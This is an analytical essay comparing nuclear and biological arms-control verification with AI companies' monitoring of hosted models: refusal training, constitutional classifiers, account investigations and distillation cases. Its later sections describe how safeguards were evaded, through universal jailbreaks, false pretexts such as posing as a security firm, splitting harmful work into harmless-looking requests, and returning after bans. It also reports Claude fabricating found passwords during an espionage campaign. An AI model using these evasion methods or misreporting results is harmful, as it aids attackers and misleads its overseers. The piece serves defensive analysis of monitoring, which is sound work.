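If one missile in ten carries an extra warhead, the chance that ten inspections of one missile each will find at least one such missile is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Twenty inspections, two years' worth, raise the chance to about 88 per cent, and 29 raise it to 95 per cent. This assumes that every missile is equally likely to be chosen each time and that inspectors always notice an extra warhead.

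Suppose a country has 300 missiles and puts two extra warheads on each of 30. It gains 60 warheads, about 4 per cent of the treaty's limit, and runs a 65 per cent risk of discovery each year. If the missiles have room, it can gain the same 60 by putting six extra warheads on each of ten, which lowers the yearly risk to about 29 per cent. If only one missile were overloaded, inspectors would have about a 3 per cent chance of finding it in a year.

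The real chances of detection could be lower. Some Type One inspections went to bomber bases, and nobody could inspect a submarine at sea, so a country that overloaded only the missiles on patrol might go undetected for a long time. But inspectors could use intelligence to choose a suspicious base, which would improve their chances.

False alarms were much less of a problem than in plutonium accounting, because inspectors could count the warheads on a missile and compare the number with the declaration. Finding a fifth warhead on a missile declared with four would prove the declaration false, even if the country's total was still below the limit of 1,550.

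The inspections were therefore good at catching large-scale cheating and, as in Harold Brown's double bind, a few extra warheads would have mattered little. This is how a system that checked so few missiles could still meet the standard of effective verification. Random checks would do less for an AI company. If one conversation in a million helps someone plan an attack, a company that reads 10,000 at random has about a 1 per cent chance of finding any. A company can use sampling to estimate how common misuse is, but if a single conversation can do serious harm, it has to screen them all.

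### The halt and the suspension

The two countries held 328 inspections before March 2020, about as many as the treaty allowed in that time. They then agreed to pause inspections because of COVID-19 but continued to exchange data. In August 2022 Russia refused to let inspections resume. It argued that resuming them would give the United States an unfair advantage, because Western sanctions made it hard for Russian inspectors to travel.

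In January 2023 the State Department reported that Russia was not complying with New START, the first such finding since 2011. Russia had refused inspections and failed to attend meetings of the treaty's joint commission, which had last met in October 2021. The commission decided by consensus, so it could not have settled the matter over Russia's objection.

President Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending the treaty. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, he wanted the United States to end its support for Ukraine, and Britain and France to join arms control talks, before Russia would resume it. Russia stopped exchanging data but said it would keep to the central limits. The United States responded by withholding its own data and, in June, revoking the visas of Russian inspectors.

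The State Department's later findings give some idea of what the United States had lost. Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes the department's repeated judgement that Russia "did not engage in any large-scale activity above the Treaty limits". But the department thought Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and might have exceeded it by a small number at times. In the same report, as quoted in Defence Blog's *Russia violates nuclear pact terms*, the department complained that the United States no longer had "critical tools" for judging whether Russia was keeping to the limits.

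Inspections alone might not have settled the doubt about Russia's compliance in 2024, since ten random checks could easily miss a few extra warheads. But Russia would also have had to declare its total twice a year and the number on each missile at an inspected base, and a false number could have exposed a violation. Without those declarations, American intelligence could still rule out a large violation but was less able to detect a small one.

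The inspections had lasted partly because they were reciprocal. A government that closed its bases to inspectors could expect to lose access to the other side's. By 2023 Russia was willing to lose that access. The United States could respond only by closing its own bases, which gave it no further information about Russian missiles.

Russia kept all its missiles after it ended the New START inspections. A customer who refuses to let an AI company monitor a hosted model loses access to it, so the company's monitoring is more secure than a treaty's in this respect. The customer can still move to a provider that monitors less.

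### After the expiry

The treaty allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the central limits for another year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same, but it did not offer to resume inspections. The United States had not formally replied by 5 February 2026, when the treaty expired and President Trump called for "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of an extension, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?*. Later that month Christopher Yeaw of the State Department said he knew of no informal agreement to keep to the limits, according to the Libertarian Institute's *US Official Says No ‘Gentlemen’s Agreement’ with Russia to Continue Compliance* (2026).

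*No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (Schneider, 2026) defended Trump's decision. The best argument for it is that the United States would have been limiting its own weapons in exchange for a promise it could not properly check. But it had already been in that position for three years, and refusing the offer did not bring the inspectors back. The refusal also removed Russia's stated reason for restraint. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told a congressional committee that if the United States began adding warheads, Russia could do so faster, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. The stored warheads that New START had not counted would make this possible.

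The American government wants the next agreement to include China. On 28 September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that arms control talks between the United States and Russia should have started "yesterday" (*Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. No arms control negotiations had begun by December, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

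The Arms Control Association wants the three countries, along with Britain and France, to freeze the size of their nuclear forces and pledge not to add warheads to existing missiles and bombers. Satellites could help check the freeze, because new silos and submarines are hard to hide. Checking the pledge would again require inspectors to look under miss
ile nose cones and count the warheads.

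## The Biological Weapons Convention, a ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons of mass destruction. By late 2022, 184 states had joined, according to CBW Events, a newsletter that follows the convention's meetings. The convention has no inspectors, no list of forbidden microbes and no agency to check that members comply. An inspector at a missile base can prove a violation by finding one more reentry vehicle than the owner declared, but inspectors have no equally simple test for biological weapons.

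### A ban on purposes

Members promise never to develop, make or keep microbes or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, or weapons designed to spread them. Specialists call this the general purpose criterion. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that the convention prohibits everything relevant unless somebody holds it for a permitted purpose, in a suitable type and amount. The negotiators had good reason not to list forbidden microbes instead, since a list would have stopped vaccine research and missed any pathogen that scientists discovered or made later.

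The drawback is that purpose is hard to see. A weapons plant and a maker of anthrax vaccine for cattle both grow the bacterium in a fermenter and harvest its spores. The weapons plant uses a lethal strain instead of a weakened one, and turns the spores into a powder fine enough to reach the lungs. But makers of a common insecticide also dry tonnes of spores from a close relative of the anthrax bacterium, and a defence laboratory that tests vaccines or masks needs the lethal strain and may have to spray it.

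Inspectors also cannot keep accounts of bacteria as they do of plutonium, because bacteria multiply. A bacterium that weighs a trillionth of a gram and divides every half hour would have about a gram of descendants after 20 hours, if they had enough food. A government can burn its whole stock before an inspection and then grow another from a vial.

The United States accepted a treaty it could not check because it had already decided to give up biological weapons. President Nixon ended the American programme in November 1969, on advice that nuclear weapons were a sufficient deterrent and that biological weapons would mainly help poorer countries. A British draft treaty that year would have had the UN Secretary-General investigate complaints. The Soviet Union would not accept inspections, and in 1971 the superpowers agreed on a text without them.

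A member that suspects another may ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each had a veto. No member complained to the Council until 2022, when Russia accused the United States of weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. Only China voted with Russia. In 1986 members also agreed to exchange annual reports on their laboratories and outbreaks, but many do not send them, and nobody checks the reports that arrive.

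### Sverdlovsk and the secret Soviet programme

The Soviet Union ratified the convention in 1975 while expanding the programme it had promised to end. Biopreparat, founded around 1973, ran much of the work under the cover of the civilian drug industry, and also made real medicines. The programme, including the army's laboratories, employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, who ran Biopreparat's plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, later said the plant could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax powder in under a year.

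An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in the south of Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals, which was plausible because livestock in the region often caught the disease. Reports of an accident at a military laboratory reached the West within months. In March 1980 the United States asked Moscow for an explanation, and Moscow answered that infected meat was the cause.

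American officials suspected the laboratory but could not prove it, and another accusation soon damaged their credibility. In 1981 they said that the Soviet Union and its allies were spraying a fungal poison, "yellow rain", over villages in Laos and Cambodia. The accusation was probably mistaken. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and other scientists found that the yellow samples were largely pollen and argued that they were bee droppings. When Soviet doctors toured the United States in 1988 to present the meat story, many scientists, including Meselson, found it believable.

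Two Sverdlovsk pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had meanwhile hidden tissue samples from the KGB. The samples showed the chest damage typical of breathing in spores. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, conceded that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson then took a team to the city to ask families where the victims had been on Monday 2 April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip, about four kilometres long, that began at the military laboratory. Animals had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away, and the wind had blown in that direction that day. The team estimated that the laboratory had released between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores.

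Western governments learned of the outbreak within a year, but it took 13 years and the collapse of the Soviet state to establish the cause. They also badly underestimated the programme behind it until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Alibek, by then Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992. Wasil and colleagues blame the long failure on the lack of verification and too much reliance on governments' reports about themselves.

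Once they knew, British and American leaders pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private to avoid weakening him. In January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites and saw equipment that made little sense for the vaccine work their hosts described. The hosts denied any weapons work. That December Alibek joined a Soviet team that toured American sites. He later wrote that he had seen no weapons programme there, but that Moscow wanted a report saying there was one. A 1992 agreement provided for more visits on both sides, but they tapered off within a few years, and Russia has never opened its military laboratories to foreign inspectors.

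### The protocol that the United States rejected

In 1991 the convention's members asked a group of government experts whether verification was scientifically possible. During 1992 and 1993 the group examined 21 measures, including satellite pictures, trade records, sampling and permanent inspectors. It concluded that no single measure would be enough, but some combinations could help show whether a country was complying.

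Negotiations on a protocol began in 1995 and went slowly. A working text from the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) has square brackets around wording that governments had not accepted, including the duty to file a declaration, the 60-day deadline, the organisation that would receive the declaration, and the word "verification".

By spring 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had written a 210-page compromise. Governments would declare their biodefence programmes, their most secure laboratories and many vaccine plants. A new agency would visit some of the declared sites at random, ask about doubtful declarations, and investigate alleged violations at a member's request. Hosts could restrict what visitors saw to protect secrets.

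On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol and said that redrafting would not make it acceptable. He argued that it would not help the United States detect cheating, because a cheat could hide a small programme or pass it off as lawful work, and that it would do little to deter a determined government. He also argued that visitors under the protocol could learn commercial secrets from the world's largest drug industry, and could find out from biodefence laboratories which attacks the United States was unprepared for.

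European and other supporters replied that nobody had expected the protocol to catch every cheat, but that visits would make a secret programme more expensive and give governments a way to settle doubts. Several countries had held trial visits at their own plants and reported that managers could protect confidential information. The United States had also accepted inspections of its chemical industry under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Some supporters complained that the United States had rejected the text as weak after its own negotiators insisted on weaker visits.

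In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that American agencies had secretly built a small germ factory from commercial parts and a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and that they planned to make a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax. Officials described the work as defensive. It may well have been, but the United States would hardly have believed Iran if it had said the same about similar work.

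Mahley was right that the protocol would not have detected a small, well-hidden programme. His argument is weaker for a programme the size of Biopreparat, because many of its institutes were large, known biotechnology sites that Moscow would have had to declare, and in 1991 experts became suspicious of them within days. Besides commercial secrecy and biodefence, the negotiators disagreed about export controls, which several developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. The negotiations stopped in 2001, although their mandate formally still exists.

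### The working group in 2026

Members put verification back on the agenda in 2022, when they set up a working group that decides by consensus. Its ninth session met in Geneva from 17 to 21 August 2026. By the end, diplomats had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The agreed passages bind no one until the group agrees on the whole text. Its last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December.

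On verification, the members agree that a review conference in 2027 should create another working group. An earlier version, the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), would have asked the new group to study compulsory declarations, on-site and off-site checks, and rapid investigations that protect secrets. The group would report to the following review conference, due in 2032, so if the diplomats succeed in December, they will have agreed to discuss verification for another five years.

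Even the scope of that discussion was hard to settle. The United States wanted to limit it to the convention's first two articles, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy existing stocks, while other countries wanted to include the promise of scientific cooperation. The United States also raised questions about the words "legally-binding". On the last day of the August session, a Dutch diplomat proposed that the new group discuss prohibited activities, agents and their quantities, and equipment. Everyone accepted this, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations.

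Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The convention's permanent office has three regular staff and a fourth whose post expires in 2027, while the IAEA employs more than 2,000 people. The 2025 draft would increase the office's staff to seven.

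### Why inspectors count warheads but not fermenters

An inspection makes cheating easier to detect, but it also teaches a rival things that would be useful in a war. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches. Leaving out a discount for the future, the two can keep a deal without inspections only if:

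[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the watching state can offer for compliance, G is what the cheat gains from having the weapon, and k is the cost of trying. If λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1, the right side is 4, and the deal holds only if τ is at least one third.

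If satellites and spies cannot detect cheating reliably enough, the watched state can admit inspectors. But if the inspectors learn too much, the watching state may gain more by breaking the deal and attacking than by keeping it. No treaty is possible when every inspection thorough enough to expose cheating also reveals too much. New START avoided this problem by letting each side cover its warheads while inspectors counted them.

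Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq, one of their main cases, obstructed inspectors after 1991 even though it no longer had weapons to hide, because it expected the United States to use the inspectors' findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The Soviet Union refused inspections while hiding an enormous programme. Since states with and without weapons have both resisted inspection, a refusal is poor evidence of guilt.

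Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask why the trade-off is worse for some technologies. They look at how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If the uses look alike, monitors have to look more closely. If the technology is widespread, a close look reveals secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty. Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies, including these:

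| | Few uses | Widespread uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Warships |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology | Biotechnology, cyber weapons, drones |

They call the bottom right corner a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology falls outside it because a visitor to an enrichment plant learns little about a country's tanks or its drug industry. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets but did not mention any wider military risk, and West Germany accepted inspections. A visitor to a drug company, by contrast, might see processes worth billions that have no connection with weapons.

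The theory's best evidence comes from rockets, because military and space rockets became easier to tell apart. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on missiles, but the Soviets launched satellites and tested missiles with the same boosters from the same sites. The United States demanded inspections, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in silos and looked quite different from space rockets. The Americans dropped their demand, and the two sides signed SALT I.

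The evidence from biology is weaker. The Biological Weapons Convention is an arms control treaty in the "dead zone", where, under Vaynman and Volpe's theory, there should be none. They still count it as support for the theory because its lack of verification made it a flawed treaty. That is reasonable, but it means that they could have counted either a missing treaty or a weak one as support.

Chemical weapons are a harder test. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, even though it also bans purposes, chemistry is at least as widespread in the economy as biotechnology, and many chemical products have both civilian and military uses. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to the small role chemical weapons had in armed forces, but they describe biological weapons in the same way. Quantity may be a better explanation. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, which does not reproduce, so inspectors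 can follow the ingredients. Politics also mattered, since chemical companies helped shape the inspection rules, while American drug companies fought random visits.

Iraq also had a biological weapons programme, and inspectors found it, although its main factory had passed as an animal feed plant for four years. UN teams discovered that in 1988 Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria, while its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. Iraq could not account for the difference, and in July 1995 it admitted making anthrax and botulinum toxin. It admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with biological agents only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected the next month.

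Inspectors can therefore detect a large biological programme even though its equipment looks civilian. But Iraq had accepted their powers after losing a war, and no government has offered such access voluntarily, which fits Coe and Vaynman's argument. Their model is less realistic about errors, because its monitors can miss cheating but never accuse an innocent state. In biology, where a vaccine plant can look like a weapons plant, inspections would regularly produce false alarms.

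AI services face the same trade-off between detection and secrecy, except that the provider already holds its customers' requests. A bank that uses a model to search its own software for flaws may not want the provider to keep a record of those flaws. The provider must then monitor less or lose a legitimate customer.

### A norm or a false assurance

Defenders of the convention point to how few countries have built biological weapons. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) calls this an underlying success in which the convention had a major part. The convention's contribution is hard to measure, because armies also found the weapons slow, unpredictable and dangerous to their own troops. The ban forced the Soviet Union to work in secret, which made every senior scientist a possible informant. It also obliges members to outlaw such weapons at home, so police can arrest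 someone for preparing one before anybody is hurt. And because the convention made the Soviet programme illegal, Britain and the United States could demand that the Soviets comply when Pasechnik defected.

Critics answer that a treaty nobody can check restrains only honest governments and encourages them to relax. The Soviet programme grew fastest after Moscow had signed. South Africa ratified the convention in 1975 and started a secret programme in the 1980s. But Nixon had given up American biological weapons more than two years before anyone signed the treaty. The United States therefore did not disarm out of trust in it, which weakens the critics' case. The real danger was to defence, because a government that believed the Soviet declarations had less reason to stockpile vaccines.

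An AI company that relied on its terms of use in the same way would be taking a larger risk, because a dangerous model may give users a skill they lack, while the convention gave the Soviet Union no new ability. This is one reason companies now put technical safeguards against biological misuse on their models.

Nuclear suppliers made inspection a condition of sale, but Article X of the convention gives every member a right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of biological equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes, without requiring inspection. Exporting countries have still kept their own export controls, and importing countries have objected to them for decades. The issue was still among the most contested at the August session, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Some governments prioritized access to the technology,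 while others insisted on their right to refuse a sale that might help someone make a weapon.

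## How AI companies watch hosted models and what they have caught

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can inspect every request and answer, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI both do this in several layers. Biology is the best example because the special filters Anthropic introduced in 2025 at first covered only biological weapons. Each layer catches some misuse that the others miss, but none shows what a user does with an answer.

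### Training a model to refuse

The oldest layer of protection is the model's own training. After only its first round of training, a language model will continue almost any text, including a recipe for a weapon. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good refusals and reward it for answers that human or AI graders prefer. According to Anthropic, this further training was part of the baseline protection for every Claude model before May 2025.

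The model's decision to refuse is based only on the current conversation, so a false but believable reason for asking may get it to answer. Refusal training also changes the model's behavior without removing its knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that someone who can retrain the model can undo refusal training with a few dozen harmful examples, and that rewording a request can sometimes get past it. A refusal alone has no consequences for the user, who can ask again unless another system has recorded the attempt.

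### Classifiers on requests and answers

Anthropic added classifiers in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. The company had not established that Opus 4 could do this but could no longer rule it out, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

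To build the classifiers, staff wrote a "constitution" that sorted uses of the model into three groups: forbidden, sensitive but possibly acceptable, and clearly acceptable. A language model then generated sample requests and answers for each group, and engineers trained the classifiers on these samples. The classifiers read requests and answers as they pass through the service and block those that would help with a biological weapon.

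Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to make it hard to find universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question. It did not design them to withhold single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of sarin. Making a weapon takes a long time and many steps, so an amateur would need help repeatedly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier misses one harmful request in 20. If each miss were independent, a user who needed ten different answers and tried once for each would get all ten only about once in 10 trillion attempts. A universal jailbreak would make the misses no longer independent.

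Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested an early version of the classifiers on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent and raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. People did better than the machine when Anthropic invited the public to attack the system in February 2025. Four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels of the test, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic later paid outsiders for any jailbreaks they reported, and this testing found a few more that might have worked. The company said it had fixed them and that it aimed to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks of each new discovery.

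OpenAI built a similar system. According to the system card (a document on a model's tests and risks) for its o3 and o4-mini models of April 2025, testers spent about 1,000 hours producing 309 dangerous conversations about biology. An automated monitor caught all but four of them, or 98.7 per cent. OpenAI noted that the test did not cover users who change their approach after being blocked. Since releasing ChatGPT agent in July 2025, OpenAI has used a fast classifier to pick out conversations about biology and then a slower model to judge whether the answer would help someone make a weapon.

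These percentages are hard to compare because each company wrote its own test. Neither figure predicts how often a patient, skilled attacker would succeed.

### The wider filter on Claude Fable 5

The classifiers of 2025 were meant to stop amateurs from copying known weapons, but by June 2026 Anthropic was also worried about experts who might develop new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that its newest model did not quite reach the company's threshold for that danger, though this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic therefore released the model to a small number of trusted partners as Mythos 5 and to everyone as Fable 5, which has additional classifiers for biology, chemistry and hacking.

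When a request triggers one of these classifiers in Anthropic's own apps, a weaker Claude model answers instead and the app tells the user. A student flagged by mistake gets a slightly worse answer instead of none. False alarms therefore do less harm, so the company can use a more cautious filter.

Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions, because the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months. Someone who asked about a blood test could be switched to the weaker model. On 7 August the company introduced a retrained classifier that cut these switches by about 85 per cent in its tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to the weaker model, so professional biologists could not use Fable 5 for much of their work.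 Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, also has extra biology safeguards, according to its *System Card* (2026).

The August announcement gives no figure for the harmful requests that the new classifier misses. It says only that the classifier still "generally" reacts to harmful and dual-use research. Any company can reduce false alarms by making a classifier less sensitive, so the 85 per cent reduction does not show whether this one became more accurate.

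Monitoring can also fail because a classifier is not switched on. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that contractors had held 133 million conversations with its models over eleven months without the biology filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company had not noticed the gap at the time. The discovery led it to raise its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though no higher than "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent reading of the document. Contractors are probably less dangerous than anonymous customers, but a company that can overlook a missing filter for eleven months cannot assume that its monitoring covers everything it is designed to cover.

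### False alarms among 100 million conversations

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose that a service has 100 million conversations a day and that 10 of them are malicious. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The classifier catches all 10, and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the rest:

100,000,000 × 0.001 = about 100,000 false flags a day

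Only one flag in 10,000 is genuine. If a reviewer needs five minutes per flag, the company must employ more than 1,000 people working eight hours a day to find ten genuine cases a day. Each reviewer would see one about every 100 working days, and might well have stopped expecting one by then.

Now suppose the company offers the dangerous capability only in a tier with 10,000 conversations a day. The same classifier produces about 10 false flags a day, which one person can read in under an hour. If malicious conversations are as rare in this tier as elsewhere, one occurs about every 1,000 days, and still only one flag in 10,000 is genuine. But the reviewer now has time to investigate every flag properly, ask the customer what the work is for, and check the reply. This is the best statistical argument for limiting a dangerous capability to a small group.

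The company could instead use a second classifier to check whatever the first one flags. If the second classifier wrongly confirmed 1 per cent of the false flags, reviewers would have 1,000 false flags a day to read. This works only if the two classifiers make different mistakes. Or the company could block every flagged conversation automatically and employ no reviewers, but then it would turn away about 100,000 innocent requests a day and learn nothing about the ten malicious ones.

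### Reviewing accounts and comparing conversations

Anthropic also runs slower monitors on stored conversations. They are more accurate than the live classifiers because they can take more time, but they find problems only after the user has the answer. Staff use them to find out which jailbreaks got through and to estimate how often this happens. The monitors can check only conversations that Anthropic still has on record. It sometimes keeps them for 30 days, and it has agreed with some business customers to store none.

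Investigating a blocked request can reveal more than the classifier that blocked it could. In May 2026, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application proposing experiments that could make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and escape the immune system. The researchers seemed to be civilians but planned to work at a military institute. When investigators looked into the account, they found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform's developers had also set it up to send questions that Claude refused to a competitor's model.

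A company can detect some misuse only by comparing many accounts. One example is distillation, training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models, but a competitor can also use it to copy a model without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, 13 million of them by MiniMax.

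A typical request was for Claude to analyse some data and explain its reasoning, which many honest customers also want. The investigators noticed hundreds of accounts sending variations of the same request tens of thousands of times. Some accounts shared payment methods or were active at the same moments. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with other customers' requests to make them harder to spot. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

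According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint to a US House committee, saying that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

Copying matters for the access rule because a copied model, like the plants built from A. Q. Khan's centrifuge designs, runs beyond the original owner's control. Anthropic says its experiments showed that copying can pass on dangerous biological or hacking abilities even if the copied exchanges hardly mention those subjects, so a filter for biology would not flag them.

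### Identity checks and suspension

A provider can also check who its users are. Anthropic does not sell its services in China, but users there have reached Claude through resellers, invented identities and rented American servers. The Frontier Model Forum notes that people can use stolen documents to pass identity checks, and that the checks may deter honest users who need anonymity. Stricter checks can justify looser filters for selected customers, and Anthropic has offered some vetted organisations exemptions from its biology classifiers since 2025.

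In one of the hacking cases that Anthropic reported in September 2026, criminals avoided any such check by stealing a legitimate corporate customer's access key. They used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Companies can close accounts quickly, but banned users come back. The operator of the virologists' platform was back within days of the bans in May. Anthropic attributes the largest copying campaign so far to Alibaba, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, about nine times the total it had reported for three companies in February. When Anthropic closed one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another group.

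A suspended violator still loses time and money, and may turn to a worse tool. Anthropic's classifiers pushed one researcher, who was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, towards older, weaker Claude models with fewer safeguards. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks, all with these older models, and Anthropic judged that the models had given mostly clerical help.

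### What the biology filters let through

The September report describes five biology cases. The filters stopped the chikungunya application and kept the bird flu researcher on weaker models, but they let through most of the work in the other three cases.

One user used Claude Opus 5 to write a complete grant application on viruses related to smallpox in about an hour. The classifiers did not block it, because its stated aim was to weaken a virus. Two other researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, mostly with medical aims. One asked Claude to keep descriptions of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports. Anthropic says its classifier let these projects through by design, because it was meant to keep novices away from known weapons, and the researchers were experts working on new molecules.

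It is unclear whether any of the five cases was misuse in the sense that matters to the access rule. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and says it banned the toxin researchers for using Claude from countries where it is not available. The same experiments could have led to a vaccine or a painkiller. An outsider could see the work but not be sure of its purpose, as at a Soviet biotechnology institute. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its best biological capabilities only to users it has checked. The cases support this conclusion, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in it because it sells such access.

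### After the answer leaves the service

A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets, and the safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests. The group test-fired a rocket and within hours asked Claude to work out what had gone wrong, so Anthropic infers that the test failed. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation software that worked without Claude.

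In biology, the companies that make DNA may notice what an AI company cannot. People who want to turn a genetic sequence into real DNA usually have to order it from one of these companies, which can compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a critical chokepoint but notes that the law did not require such screening and that not every company did it. If AI providers and DNA companies exchanged warnings, they could follow a project across two stages instead of one, but they would have to share information about customers who are nearly all innocent.

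AI companies also do not know how much their models' answers help users. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Some could use AI models, while the others had only the internet. The novices attempted tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. About 5 per cent of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with nearly 7 per cent of those without, a difference that chance could easily produce.

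So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The novices with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 times, a reduction, to 2.62 times. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

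Later tests of those stronger models mostly stop at the planning stage. Anthropic asked six pairs, each with a biologist and an expert in using AI, to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. They had 16 hours and an almost unrestricted version of Mythos 5. Three of the pairs included a specialist in plant disease, but two of the three pairs without one produced better plans than any pair with a specialist. Graders thought the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without the model. In another trial, five teams planned biological attacks with the model's help, and every plan had critical gaps.

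A good plan may still fail if the person carrying it out cannot keep cells alive. The laboratory trial had people do practical work, but with old models, and the planning exercises that used new models involved no laboratory work. Nobody has published a test of laboratory work with new models, so a company that blocks 1,000 dangerous requests cannot tell whether it has prevented an attack or only stopped people who would have failed anyway.

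### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Harm is easier to establish in hacking, because a break-in leaves a victim. Anthropic detected the best-known case in mid-September 2025. A group that it believes worked for the Chinese state was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the break-ins succeeded, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

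People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the detailed work. It searched networks for weaknesses, wrote programs to exploit them, and sorted the stolen data. The operators told Claude they worked for a security company testing its clients' defences. The model and its filters missed what was happening because harmful work can often be divided into requests that look harmless individually.

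Anthropic eventually detected the group because of the volume of its activity. It then spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, closing accounts as it found them and warning some of the targets. The report does not give a starting date, so outsiders cannot calculate how long detection took, but it came too late for the organisations that had already lost data. By Nitze's test, monitoring was effective only for the targets that the group had not yet broken into.

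Claude's mistakes also slowed the group down. It sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work, or presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results. Better models will presumably make fewer of these errors, so a provider should not count the errors as a safeguard.

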